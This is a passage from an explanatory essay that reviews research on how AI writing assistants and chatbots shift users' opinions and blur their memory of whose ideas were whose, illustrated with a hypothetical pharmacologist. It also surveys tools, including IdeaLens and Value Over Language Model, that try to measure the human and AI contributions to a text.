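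Laziness explains only part of the effect on what people wrote. Participants accepted only 11.5% of their sentences whole from the assistant, and those who spent four to six minutes on the post still leaned towards its side. Persuasion by argument doesn't fit the results very well either, because it should grow as a person reads more arguments, but the shift was there from the first sentence. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly infer their opinions from what they find themselves writing. Few participants noticed the influence, and even among those who probably disagreed with the assistant, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

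Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) describes their first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In it, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote with a GPT-3.5 assistant that favoured testing, one read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and one had no help. The assistant moved attitudes by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with no help, and it moved them more than the list did.

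Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested words. These users were self-selected, not a random sample. But Jakesch and colleagues had found that people accept fewer suggestions when they disagree with them, so those who refused were probably already less favourable to testing, which should have made a shift towards it harder to find. This result is the closest experimental parallel to the pharmacologist's four rejected explanations.

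In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether warning people about the assistant's bias would reduce its influence. They measured the opinions of 1,097 people some weeks in advance, then had each of them write about the death penalty, voting rights for convicted felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant now ran on GPT-4. Participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's side, while those of the control group did not change. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift.

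This is fairly strong evidence against relying on a general warning, such as a line at the bottom of the screen saying that AI can be biased. It is less informative about warnings shown next to each suggestion, which Williams-Ceci thinks might work better. The experiments also measured only short-term effects.

Both teams set their assistants to take one side, so the results show how much such tools can influence people, not how much an ordinary chatbot usually does. Influence can also be unintended. In an experiment with 118 people from India and the United States, suggestions from a Western-centred model led the Indian participants to adopt Western writing styles. The comparison between the assistant and the list is probably the most useful result for the pharmacologist, because her chat gave her something like the list. The editor that finishes her sentences would be more like the assistant,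 which had the larger effect.

### What counts as a good idea

AI suggestions may also change the standard a researcher uses to judge ideas, including ideas that didn't involve AI. Suppose that a week after the chat, a colleague hesitantly says that the drug seems weaker in winter too. A month earlier, the pharmacologist would have been curious. But she has since got used to explanations that come with a mechanism and an obvious test, so the remark seems too vague to pursue. Using the chatbot may be why she drops the idea, even though winter never came up in the chat.

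Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested whether researchers' judgments of ideas change. They recruited 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University and collected 7,938 ratings in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. In each round, every participant rated six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a recent paper in their field. The human idea was the same in both rounds, though nobody had told participants it would return.

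The average rating rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise may be due to chance. The weight that researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity didn't change significantly either. Zhang and colleagues mostly found inconsistency. The agreement between a researcher's two ratings of the same idea was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect. "Drifts" is therefore too strong a word for this result, since it suggests movement in one direction.

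The study also can't show that AI ideas caused any of the change, because every participant saw them in both rounds. A comparison group that rated only human ideas would have helped. Zhang and colleagues think exposure to AI ideas may have shifted people's standards between rounds, but they find it equally plausible that people had become more familiar with the rating scales or had read something new.

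Better evidence that an AI system can change people's own judgments comes from a much simpler task. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2025) asked people whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. After each answer, participants saw a biased AI system's verdict and could change their minds. Over 300 rounds, working with this system made their judgments more biased. Judging faces at a glance is very different from judging a hypothesis over several weeks, so the study shows only that this kind of influence is possible.

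Researchers can also adopt an AI's standards directly, by asking a chatbot which of their ideas is best. Chen and colleagues collected 70 one-page proposals from student teams, some of which had worked with AI. Human reviewers gave the two kinds of proposal similar marks, while GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, scored the AI-assisted ones higher. The gap was largest for how broadly an idea could apply. Teams with and without AI tackled the same research question in only one of 20 cases, so the higher scores may reflect the topics rather than the AI assistance. If AI assistance did raise the scores, a researcher who lets a chatbot both suggest and rank ideas will tend to keep the ones it helped with.

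### From the average to one person

Most of these experiments assign people to groups at random, which makes the groups alike on average at the start. Any later difference must then come from the treatment or from chance. This is why Jakesch and colleagues can say that their assistant changed people's opinions, even though they never saw what any user would have thought without it.

But a difference between groups doesn't show which people changed. Out of 100 people in the control group, 35 said that social media was good for society. Out of 100 who used the assistant that favoured social media, 45 did. If the assistant moved nobody away from that view, 10 of the 45 gave that answer because of the assistant and 35 would have given it anyway. Any one of the 45 therefore has a 10 in 45 chance, or about 22%, of being among those 10.

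Even that figure assumes that the assistant turned nobody against social media. If it annoyed some users enough to do so, it must have won over more than 10 others to produce the same totals. At the extreme, it persuaded all 45 who said yes and changed the minds of another 35 who would have said yes without it. The experiment is compatible with anything between these cases.

Larger samples would make the 35 and the 45 more precise but would not narrow this range. Researchers also randomise people rather than thoughts, so Doshi and Hauser can show that AI ideas changed the stories in a group, but not which sentence in a particular story would have been different without the AI ideas.

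The AI's influence on a single answer is sometimes easier to see. Glickman and Sharot recorded each person's answer before showing the AI's. People changed 32.7% of their answers when the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% when it agreed. If they would have changed about 0.3% of their answers anyway, the AI caused about 99% of the changes that followed a disagreement. The true share may be a little lower, since an AI that agrees with people may also discourage second thoughts. Even so, we can be fairly sure that the AI caused any one of those changes.

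That works because people rarely changed those answers by themselves, but judgments of research ideas are much less steady. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one researcher's rating of an idea has to move by about 4.4 points out of 10 before they can be 95% confident that her opinion has really changed. An AI system could shift her rating by two or three points without the change looking any different from her ordinary inconsistency.

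The pharmacologist did not write down her own guess before she asked the chatbot why the drug worked less well at night, so she can compare her later answer only with her memory of what she believed beforehand.

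## Can people tell from memory or feeling which ideas were theirs?

Suppose the pharmacologist submits her night-shift trial to a journal eight months after the chat, and the journal asks what AI contributed to the idea. She never saved the conversation, but she can ask herself what she remembers and whether the idea feels like hers. Psychologists have tested both kinds of evidence and found that people make large errors with each.

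### How people work out where a memory came from

Source memory is memory of where an idea came from, not of the idea itself. Most people know that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but hardly any could say who told them.

The leading account of source memory is the source monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out in 1993. According to the framework, people infer a memory's source from what the memory is like, because the memory has no label that gives its source. If they read something, they may remember how the page looked. If they heard it from a colleague, they may remember the room, the time of day or how they felt. If they thought of it themselves, the memory tends to include traces of mental effort, such as false starts.

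The pharmacologist may remember that the liver came last on a list, which would answer the journal's question. If she has forgotten the list, she may still remember the week she spent with the blood data, ruling out one explanation after another. She did do that work, but she was testing the idea, and eight months later she may find it hard to distinguish that from thinking it up.

Effort can mislead people about whose idea was whose, even when the effort has nothing to do with the problem. In one set of experiments, people solved anagrams, sometimes while squeezing a handgrip. They claimed more of a partner's answers as their own when they felt a lot of effort during the work and less effort as the solution appeared. They made fewer of these mistakes when they paid attention to the source of the effort.

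When a memory has too little detail, people judge whether an idea was theirs by how familiar it seems or by its fluency, which is how easily it comes to mind. Zindulka and colleagues point out that people can mistake fluency for a sign that they produced something themselves. They suspect that language models may create especially convincing illusions of authorship because their text is so easy to read.

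### Claiming another person's idea

Unconscious plagiarism, or cryptomnesia, is mistaking someone else's idea for one's own because of a failure to remember its source. Brown and Murphy devised the standard experiment in 1989. Members of a group take turns suggesting answers to a problem. Later, each person tries to recall only their own answers, and then to think of answers that nobody has given. People regularly list other members' answers in both tasks.

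In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles, and they plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had. This may be due more to the task than to the computer, because Brown and Murphy had asked people to name members of a category. *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* found that this kind of plagiarism also depends on how similar the sources are, whether people are distracted, and the setting in which they try to remember.

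What people do with an idea after hearing it greatly affects whether they later remember whose it was. In *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall* (Perfect and Stark, 2012), students in groups of four thought up unusual uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. Each student then wrote three improvements to each of half the group's ideas, pictured another quarter of the ideas, and did nothing with the rest. A week later, the students listed the ideas they had come up with themselves, under instructions not to guess.

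Each quarter of the ideas included 12 from the other three students. On average, students later claimed as their own 0.3 of the 12 they had left alone, 0.5 of the 12 they had pictured, and about 1.4 of every 12 they had improved. The difference between the ideas left alone and those pictured was not significant. Students also correctly recalled about 2.4 of their own four ideas in each improved quarter, so more than a third of the improved ideas they listed as their own had come from somebody else. In a second experiment, students suggested ways to improve their university, their city and student life. They claimed 0.6 of the 12 ideas from others that they had left alone and 1.6 of every 12 they had improved.

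Earlier experiments had found the same pattern. Stark, Perfect and Newstead found in *When elaboration leads to appropriation* that improving someone else's idea once could triple the rate at which people claimed it as their own. Improving it twice could multiply that rate by as much as 13. Offering people money to avoid the error did not remove the effect, and a longer delay made it stronger.

Perfect and Stark and their colleagues tested, one at a time, several possible reasons why improving an idea leads people to claim it. The added detail does not seem to be the reason, because people who only pictured ideas that someone else had improved did not claim more of them. A preference for claiming good ideas does not seem to explain it either, since telling people that judges had rated an idea highly made no difference to what they listed as their own. Nor does the effect seem to depend on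 making an idea more personal by adapting it to one's own life, because students who improved ideas for an older adult to use claimed just as many. Their remaining explanation is that improving an idea takes the same kind of thinking as coming up with one, so people later confuse the two.

If that is right, the pharmacologist's conscientious work puts her at risk of mistaking the chatbot's liver explanation for her own. She tested it, refined it and built a trial on it, which would make it feel more like her idea than if she had read it in the chatbot's list and forgotten about it.

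### When the partner is a chatbot

Zindulka and colleagues ran the most direct test of source memory after work with AI. They gave 184 adults in Britain and the United States eight problems each, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. For each problem, participants entered five ideas of one to three words. They worked alone on half the problems and took ideas from a chatbot on the other half. They then wrote one sentence elaborating each of their 40 ideas, again alternating between working alone and using the chatbot. This produced four combinations of idea source and elaboration source, with about ten ideas in each.

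About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. Nobody had warned them about this test, and fewer than one in ten guessed beforehand what it would be about.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
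|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

People who worked alone throughout were rarely wrong about where an idea came from. The worst result, 37.7%, was for ideas the chatbot came up with and people then elaborated themselves. The pharmacologist's liver explanation is this kind of idea.

With only two possible answers, someone who remembered nothing and guessed at random would have been right half the time. People were right 37.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 33.6% to 41.9%), so forgetting alone cannot explain the score, and chance is unlikely to. Something must have pushed people towards the wrong answer. They said they had come up with about 62% of these ideas on their own.

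### Separating memory from guessing

A correct answer can come from memory or a lucky guess. Zindulka and colleagues separated the two with a multinomial processing tree, which models each answer as the result of a few steps, each with its own probability. The first step is whether the person recognises the sentence. If she does, she remembers the source of the idea with probability s. If she doesn't remember the source, she guesses "AI" with probability g.

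If a researcher remembers an idea's source with probability s, and otherwise guesses "AI" with probability g, she will answer "AI" for an AI idea with probability s + (1 − s)g. She will answer "AI" for one of her own ideas only when she guesses, with probability (1 − s)g. The difference between the two probabilities is s. A general tendency to guess one answer affects both kinds of idea equally and cancels out, so the difference must come from memory.

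Zindulka and colleagues estimated that people remembered where an idea came from in only about two cases out of five (s = 0.39), and otherwise leaned slightly towards claiming it as their own (g = 0.43). People remembered the source of a sentence more often (s = 0.62), and when they had forgotten who wrote it, they leaned towards crediting the AI (g = 0.60).

These averages cannot explain why people answered "AI" for only 37.7% of the AI's ideas when they had written the sentence themselves. Even if they had remembered nothing, guessing "AI" 43% of the time would have made them right about 43% of those ideas. Zindulka and colleagues fitted one tree for ideas across all four combinations, but the subtraction also works on each half of the table separately. When people had written the sentence themselves, they answered "AI" for 7.6% of their own ideas, which gives an s of about 0.30 and a g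 of 0.11. When the AI had written the sentence, s is 0.43 and g is 0.63.

So people who had forgotten the source of an idea, but had written the sentence about it, guessed that the idea was theirs about 89% of the time. If the chatbot had written the sentence, they usually guessed that the idea was the chatbot's. This estimate is rough and assumes that people remember the source of AI ideas as well as the source of their own. But it suggests that people judged where an idea came from by who had put it into words.

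The test encouraged this by showing participants the sentences again but not the original ideas. Showing the ideas as well might have reduced the errors. But the pharmacologist would be in much the same position if she reread her manuscript to remember where the idea for the trial came from, because the whole manuscript is in her own words.

Participants may also have recognised the style of a sentence without remembering how they wrote it. More than half said they used clues such as tone, grammar or British spelling. Zindulka and colleagues reply that people can usually tell AI text from human text only 50% to 55% of the time, and that their participants were right about sentences much more often. This reply is not very strong, because those figures come from people judging strangers' writing, and people recognise their own more easily.

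### Why confidence doesn't help

Memory errors matter more because people don't know when their memory is unreliable. Zindulka and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Average confidence was 85 for ideas that people had come up with and elaborated alone. It was still 80 for AI ideas that they had elaborated themselves, although most of their answers about these ideas were wrong.

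For AI ideas they had elaborated themselves, people were also about as confident in their wrong answers as in their correct ones. The difference was less than one point, which could easily be due to chance. When people had worked alone throughout, they were about 11 points more confident in their correct answers than in their mistakes.

At the end, participants estimated their overall scores. Their estimates for ideas averaged 1.12 times their actual scores, so someone who was right about 40 of the 60 items would typically have guessed about 45. For sentences, the ratio was 1.06. The overestimate for ideas is fairly small, but people who thought they had done well on ideas had not done significantly better than people who thought they had done badly. A researcher's claim to have a good memory for such things is therefore very little evidence of where her idea came from. Zindulka and colleagues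 conclude that honest disclosure may require software that logs the work as it happens.

### How far the result applies to researchers

The experiment differs from research in several ways. The participants were members of the public working on assigned problems, and the chatbot ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Several participants said they remembered sources more easily on topics they knew well, which might help an expert. The ideas were only a few words long, and people produced 40 in one sitting, whereas a researcher may spend months on a single hypothesis. She might remember a striking suggestion on a problem she cared about much better than one of 40 answers about plastic and bus apps.

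When participants had to use the chatbot for an idea, they could paste its text and delete parts of it, but they could not type anything. This made the software's record of sources unusually reliable, since nobody could enter their own idea as the AI's. It also excluded much of what people normally do when they develop ideas with AI, such as rephrasing suggestions, objecting to them and combining them. If Perfect and Stark are right that improving an idea makes people more likely to claim it as their own, this extra work should lead people to claim AI ideas more often, so the experiment may understate the problem.

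The software could also have recorded a participant's own idea as the AI's. If she had typed her idea into the chat, asked for a shorter version and pasted that, she would have been right to call it hers. This probably didn't happen often, since asking the chatbot for ideas was easier, but a few of the apparent errors may have been correct answers.

People may also never notice the source. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, showed 101 German speakers 84 trivia statements on mocked-up pages from six websites, three with AI-written content and three with human-written content. In a surprise test, participants recognised the statements well. When they had forgotten which site a statement came from, the probability that they still remembered it was from an AI site was indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.12 for human-written sites.

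Participants hardly remembered the individual websites either, so they may have ignored all sources, not just AI. They had little reason to care who wrote the trivia, which was for an imaginary pub quiz. A pharmacologist who asks a chatbot about her own drug has more reason to notice where the answer comes from, but nothing in the chat makes her do so, and she is probably thinking about the drug rather than the source.

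### Does it feel like mine?

If memory fails, the pharmacologist still has her sense that the idea is hers. *Who Shaped What?* (2026) notes that people judge ownership partly by effort and control. Her feeling might therefore partly reflect who contributed what. If it does, people with more control over an AI system should feel more ownership of the result.

Liu and colleagues varied how much control 54 researchers had over an AI system that wrote proposals. All participants could enter keywords, choose a starting idea and edit it. With low control, the system then wrote and revised the whole proposal. With medium control, researchers could also select the literature and request changes to individual sections. With intensive control, they could edit any sentence and answer the system's criticisms. Each group had 18 people, 17 of whom gave usable answers.

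The level of control made little visible difference to ownership. Participants who called their proposal AI work gave the AI the larger share even when they had intensive control. Among those who called it co-created, four people in the low-control group and four in the intensive group gave themselves the larger share. One low-control participant claimed 90% of the idea. Another, with intensive control, estimated that the AI had written about 90% of the text but hesitated to call the work fully the AI's because "I provided the prompts".

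The groups were too small to show that control has no effect. Liu and colleagues calculated that they needed about 160 participants to detect a medium-sized difference between the groups on their main measures, and they ran no significance tests on ownership. They suggest that the intensive controls also made the AI's work more visible, which could have cancelled out any gain in ownership. The controls did not determine who supplied the original idea or did the writing, which were the main reasons people gave for their answers.

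In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) did find that people felt more ownership of a text when they had more influence over it. Their two experiments, with 30 and 96 people, used GPT-3 to write personal texts such as postcards. The work predates journals' rules on crediting AI and is now mainly of historical interest. Its result may differ from Liu and colleagues' because of the task. People who influence a postcard mostly influence its wording, whereas a research proposal also contains an idea, which its author may have had before opening the program.

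The paper's title refers to the gap between people's sense of owning a text and what they claim publicly. Participants felt, roughly accurately, that they did not own the AI's text, but they tended not to name the AI as its author and so claimed too much credit. This problem differs from unconscious plagiarism, and better memory would not solve it.

In the larger experiment, Draxler and colleagues also compared AI ghostwriters with ghostwriters participants believed were human. People were more willing to say the text belonged to the ghostwriter when they thought the ghostwriter was a person. Both did the same kind of job, so people seem to discount a contribution because a machine made it. If the pharmacologist does this too, she could remember the chat perfectly and still give the chatbot less credit than she would have given a colleague for the same list.

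She might have good reasons, since a colleague's career depends on credit and a chatbot has no career. But a reader who wants to know where the hypothesis came from needs the same information either way. Ye notes that the credit people give an AI also depends on the kind and amount of its contribution and on whether it took the initiative. The chatbot only answered a question, so its part may seem smaller than if it had brought up the liver unprompted.

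### "I am fully in charge"

People may also overestimate how much control they had. *Who's driving?*, by Vintar, Brglez and colleagues, looked for signs of this in 125 interviews with creative professionals, including writers, designers and musicians. An AI interviewer from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had asked them how they used AI in their work, and later who or what was driving the creative decisions. Some described leaving much of the conception and execution to AI, then said things like "I am fully in charge".

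Vintar and colleagues counted phrases that expressed human or AI agency in the two kinds of answer, and used software to measure how similar other phrases were to these. They found more AI agency when people described their use of AI, and more human agency when people described who made the decisions. This is weak evidence of self-deception, because anyone asked how they use AI will talk about AI, so the questions alone could produce the difference. The researchers also counted "I use AI" as AI agency, which makes the contrast larger.

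Nine professionals from similar fields then scored the AI's contribution from 0 to 100. They read how each person used AI, but not the claims about who was in charge. On average, they gave the AI 32 for ideation, meaning the whole path from first concept to finished work, and 24 for authorship. In a quarter of the interviews, the AI scored 40 or more for authorship, which is hard to reconcile with a claim of full control.

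But the scorers did not have a reliable standard either. Only one person scored each field, and the scorer for design gave the AI 0 for authorship every time because the law does not allow an AI to be an author. In another case, a clothing company asked a photographer to add red tape and an embroidered heart to a picture of a dress. Using AI tools in Photoshop, the photographer did in 15 minutes what would have taken hours by hand. The scorer gave the AI 90 for ideation, although the client had supplied the idea. The photographer's statement, "I am driving the creative decisions most of the time", seems at least as accurate as that score.

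Vintar and colleagues say their results support their hypothesis only weakly. A person can also make every decision about ideas that all came from an AI, so we may learn little about where the ideas came from even when someone truthfully says they were in charge. We have better reason to think that people overlook AI's small contributions. Ye reports that in the work of Kim and colleagues, AI had limited influence on people's overall direction but a larger role in detailed requirements and small decisions, and that people did not always recognise this. In a drug trial, such details might include the dose, the timing of blood samples and who can take part.

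### Claiming too much and claiming too little

Most experiments on unconscious plagiarism ask people to recall only their own ideas, so they can detect when people claim someone else's idea but not when they credit someone else with their own. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, tested for both errors. Pairs of people took turns suggesting ideas, and later each person tried to recall either their own ideas or their partner's. People made both errors, but they listed their own ideas as their partner's more often than the reverse.

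Hollins and colleagues had predicted this. People remember their own ideas better, so these come to mind even when they are trying to recall a partner's. The partner's ideas are also harder to recall, which leaves less attention for checking whose each idea was. The wording of a journal's form may therefore matter. Authors asked what the AI contributed may credit it with some of their own ideas, while authors asked what they contributed themselves may claim some of the AI's.

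Improving ideas seems to change which mistake people make more often about whose they were. Hollins and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Perfect, Field and Jones in which people worked with a partner and then improved half of the ideas. When nobody had improved the ideas, people credited their own to the partner more often than they claimed the partner's, but they did the opposite with ideas they had improved. Hollins and colleagues consider this result inconclusive, partly because the partner had also posed as an expert on one of the topics.

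The chatbot experiment by Zindulka and colleagues suggests the same. If a typical participant had recognised all 40 of her sentences, then by the percentages in the table she would have claimed about 8 of the 20 AI ideas as her own and credited about 4 of her own 20 to the AI. She would have claimed too many ideas overall, but most of her own ideas that she credited to the AI would have been ones it had put into words for her.

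People also claim too much when they estimate percentages. Hollins and colleagues cite research by Ross and Sicoly in which spouses judged their share of the housework, and students and supervisors judged their share of a thesis. The shares they claimed often added up to more than 100%. Some of this excess may not be a mistake if people were reporting how much would have been lost without them, because those losses can overlap. But the usual explanation also seems plausible, which is that people remember more of their own work because they were present for all of it and only some of their partner's.

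A researcher working with a chatbot sees its finished replies but not how the model produced them, so she might expect to remember her own part of the work better. But she may also see hundreds of its suggestions for every idea of her own. When people in larger groups forget who said something, they more often attribute their own ideas to others, perhaps because most of the ideas did come from others. Heavy chatbot users could make the same mistake, though nobody seems to have tested this.

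The pharmacologist could make both errors on the same form. She will probably claim the chatbot's liver explanation as her own, because she tested it for a week and described it in her own words. Suppose she had also asked the chatbot to turn her night-shift prediction into a trial protocol. Eight months later, she would find the prediction in the chatbot's wording, next to details the chatbot had added, and she might well list it as the AI's contribution. She would then correctly report that she and the chatbot contributed one idea each, but she would credit both ideas to the wrong source.

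## Can the finished work or the conversation log show who contributed what?

Journal editors who want to know what AI contributed can examine the pharmacologist's manuscript instead of relying on her memory. If she had saved the chat, they could ask to see that too. Researchers have built tools that try to separate human and AI contributions using either the finished text or the chat log.

Most tools that examine finished text look for AI wording, which is a poor guide to where the ideas came from. *Value Over Language Model* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a scientist reviewing a paper. She finds that a proof fails when n = 2, that the authors ran a competing method with different settings, and that they left out a closely related result. She then has a language model turn her notes into a full review. An AI-wording detector would probably flag the review, although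 she found every flaw herself. It could also flag a reviewer who worked out her criticisms in her native language and had a model translate them.

Such a detector can also make the opposite mistake. If another reviewer asks a model to find the flaws and then writes them up herself, the detector won't flag the review, because the wording is hers. It wouldn't flag the pharmacologist's manuscript either, since she described the chatbot's liver explanation in her own words.

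In August 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* published an opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller that Pangram, a commercial detector of AI wording, classed as entirely AI-generated. Druckenmiller said that of course he had used AI. Paul Gigot, who edits the paper's opinion pages, answered that nobody could doubt the piece was Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) notes that Gigot offered no evidence from the writing process, such as chat logs. Gigot may well have been right that Druckenmiller endorsed the argument, but that doesn't show who came up with it.

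### Detecting AI ideas

IdeaLens is a detector designed to identify the source of a document's ideas, whoever wrote the words. Software first reduces the document to an outline. Each item names the role of a passage, such as an evaluation, and briefly describes its content. Rajendhran and colleagues trained a model on paraphrased outlines of about a million web documents, so that it had little of the original wording to learn from.

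Nobody has a million documents whose ideas come from known sources, so Rajendhran and colleagues used Pangram's labels and assumed that whoever wrote a document had usually also thought of its content. Sharma and colleagues object that such labels concern wording rather than ideas. Rajendhran and colleagues answer this objection well with a second model, which they trained on the same documents and labels but with the full text instead of outlines. It behaved like an ordinary detector of AI wording.

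In one test, AI models wrote documents from prompts of increasing detail. IdeaLens flagged 94.9% of the documents as containing AI ideas when the prompt gave only a topic, but 6.8% when it contained the full outline of a human-written document. Pangram, which detects AI-written text, still flagged 92.4% of the documents written from full outlines. In another test, 17 computer scientists wrote 50 stories from outlines of AI-generated stories they had not read. IdeaLens flagged 68% of these stories, and Pangram flagged 8%.

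IdeaLens tracks ideas much better than Pangram does. But most of the stories it missed had fantasy or speculative elements, and their writers had generally added events or details of their own. Researchers also usually add a great deal to ideas they take from a chatbot.

IdeaLens tends to class an idea as AI-generated when its details could apply to almost anything or its claims go beyond the evidence, and as human when it comes with sources a reader could look up or an admission of drawbacks. The pharmacologist's manuscript is full of blood measurements and cautions about her trial, so IdeaLens would probably class it as human even though its central hypothesis came from the chatbot. Her careful work on the hypothesis could also lead her to misremember it as her own.

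IdeaLens also gives one verdict on a whole document, and Rajendhran and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cleanly handle a mix of human and AI ideas. It detected 97% of stories from older models but only 51% to 79% of those from four newer ones.

Chen and colleagues tested whether software could recognise AI involvement in the 70 one-page research proposals described earlier, 36 from teams that had worked with AI and 34 from human-only teams. To train a classifier, they had GPT-4.1 write two methods sections for each of 1,000 published papers. They gave the model the research question and information from the paper for one section, so that its method drew on a human design, and only the question for the other.

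The best classifiers labeled about 66% to 67% of the student proposals correctly, compared with 51.4% for always guessing "with AI." A rate of 67% means 47 correct out of 70, which is compatible with a true rate of about 55% to 77%. That range should be wider, because the 70 proposals were a first draft and a revision from each of 35 teams. Some of the classifiers' success may also come from the differences in topic mentioned earlier.

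Even with a much better classifier, the journal would learn only that AI took part in the pharmacologist's work, not whether the chatbot contributed the liver explanation, the night-shift prediction or nothing important.

### What the model would have written anyway

Sharma and colleagues instead ask how much of a document a language model could have produced by itself. Their method, Value Over Language Model, is named after a baseball statistic that compares a player with a replacement any team could easily get. Here the replacement is baseline model output, which is what an AI system produces when given only the task and none of the person's ideas.

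The comparison uses surprisal, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model. If the model gives a word probability p, the word's surprisal is −log₂ p bits. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one in a million has about 20 bits. A text's surprisal is the sum of its words' surprisals.

The method has five steps:

1. A model writes a baseline document from the task description alone.
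2. Software extracts a list of separate claims from the person's document and another from the baseline.
3. The model writes a new document from each list, at about the original length.
4. The software calculates the average surprisal of each new document, given only the task description, and tests whether the one based on the person's claims is more surprising.
5. If it is, the software deletes a claim from each list and repeats the third and fourth steps. It stops when the test no longer finds a difference.

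The third step keeps an author's style from counting as a contribution. Odd phrasing would be surprising to a model even if the ideas were ordinary, so the method measures only text that the model has rewritten. In the main version of the fifth step, the software deletes the claim whose removal makes the rewritten text least surprising, so the most unexpected content is removed first.

Suppose the pharmacologist has to propose a study of why the drug works less well at night, and the proposal contains ten claims. The surprisals below are invented.

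| Claims left | Her rewritten proposal, bits per word | Rewritten baseline, bits per word | Detectable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.4 | Yes |
| 7 | 2.8 | 2.4 | Yes |
| 5 | 2.6 | 2.4 | Yes |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | No |

Her proposal becomes indistinguishable from the baseline when four of its ten claims are left, so its score is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. The liver explanation would probably be one of those four, because a chatbot suggested it when asked much the same question. The six deleted claims might include her blood measurements and the trial in night-shift workers.

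Sharma and colleagues tried the method on news articles, peer reviews and school essays, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, for all three. The results were clearest for news, where the headline served as the task. The median score was 0.7 for 100 human-written articles and 0 for articles that Llama wrote from the same headlines.

One of the human articles reported that Venezuela had detained six military and police officials. The method deleted seven of the article's ten claims, including the names of two detained men and where they were arrested. It kept three claims, most of which a model could predict from the headline: that the authorities had arrested six people, that President Maduro denied holding political prisoners, and that he accused the opposition of encouraging violence.

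For the 200 peer reviews, Sharma and colleagues report only average surprisals at each stage of deletion, from an early version of the method that shortened the text instead of extracting claims. Llama's own reviews stood apart from all the others. In a test on 200 school essays, this early version also set Llama's essays apart, but it gave another AI model's essays and human ones similar scores. Extracting claims put the other model's essays between Llama's and the human ones. Sharma and colleagues don't report this improvement for peer reviews, so we don't yet know whether the method works for the reviewer who inspired it.

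The method did prove robust to rewording. When Sharma and colleagues had a model reduce the human-written news articles to bullet points and rewrite them from those, or translate them into German or Korean and back, the surprisals stayed close to those of the originals.

It did less well with AI text from other sources. In tests of each collection of news articles as a whole, the human articles scored 1.0, but articles that another model, Qwen, wrote from headlines alone scored 0.5. Llama's own articles scored 0.6 after software had paraphrased them to evade detectors. No person had added ideas in either case. If the pharmacologist's chatbot and the journal's software run on different models, she could get credit for ideas that are typical of her chatbot but unlikely to come from the journal's model.

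The score also depends on the order in which the software deletes claims. The Venezuelan article scored 0.7 when the software deleted the most surprising claims first, but 1.0 when it deleted claims from the end of the list. Across the human articles, the two orders produced only somewhat similar rankings (Kendall's τ = 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement). A journal should therefore give little weight to the difference between a 0.6 and a 0.8.

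### How much of the text came from the prompt?

Xie and colleagues, in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2026), also use surprisal, but compare the output with the person's prompt. If y is the AI's output and x is the prompt, the human share is

(surprisal of y − surprisal of y given x) / surprisal of y.

Suppose a proposal written by the chatbot has a surprisal of 500 bits under a model given no context, and 350 bits once the model is given the pharmacologist's prompt. Her prompt accounts for the 150-bit difference, so her share is 150/500 = 0.30.

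Sharma and colleagues object that this gives people credit for merely naming the task. If the instruction "propose a study of why this drug works less well at night" alone lowered the surprisal from 500 bits to 400, anyone who typed only that sentence would get a human share of 0.20. The pharmacologist's own details would then account for only 50 of her 150 bits.

The ratio also requires the prompt, which a journal usually doesn't have. Xie and colleagues offer a version for finished text that assumes any plausible prompt would reduce the surprisal to some fixed level. If that level is 3.5 bits per word and the text averages 5, the estimated human share is 1 − 3.5/5 = 0.30. But a text with the same ideas in stranger wording might average 7 bits per word, which would raise the estimate to 0.50. Unusual wording alone can therefore raise the estimate, which is the problem that Sharma and colleagues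 tried to solve by rewriting the text.

The ratio can't show where the prompt itself came from. The pharmacologist could copy the liver explanation from one chat, paste it into another and ask for a proposal. The ratio would then count the explanation as her contribution because it was part of her prompt.

### What happens when the model improves

In the invented example, the pharmacologist's proposal scored 0.6. Suppose a journal repeats the test two years later with a better model, which produces two of her claims, including the night-shift trial, from the task description alone. Her proposal now becomes indistinguishable from the baseline when six claims are left, so its score falls to 1 − 6/10 = 0.4, even though she did the same thinking in both cases.

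This is a serious problem for any measure that compares people with a model, because models have improved quickly. The news articles' median of 0.7 was measured against a small Llama model from 2024. A current system that can search the web might find many of the names and dates that Llama could not predict.

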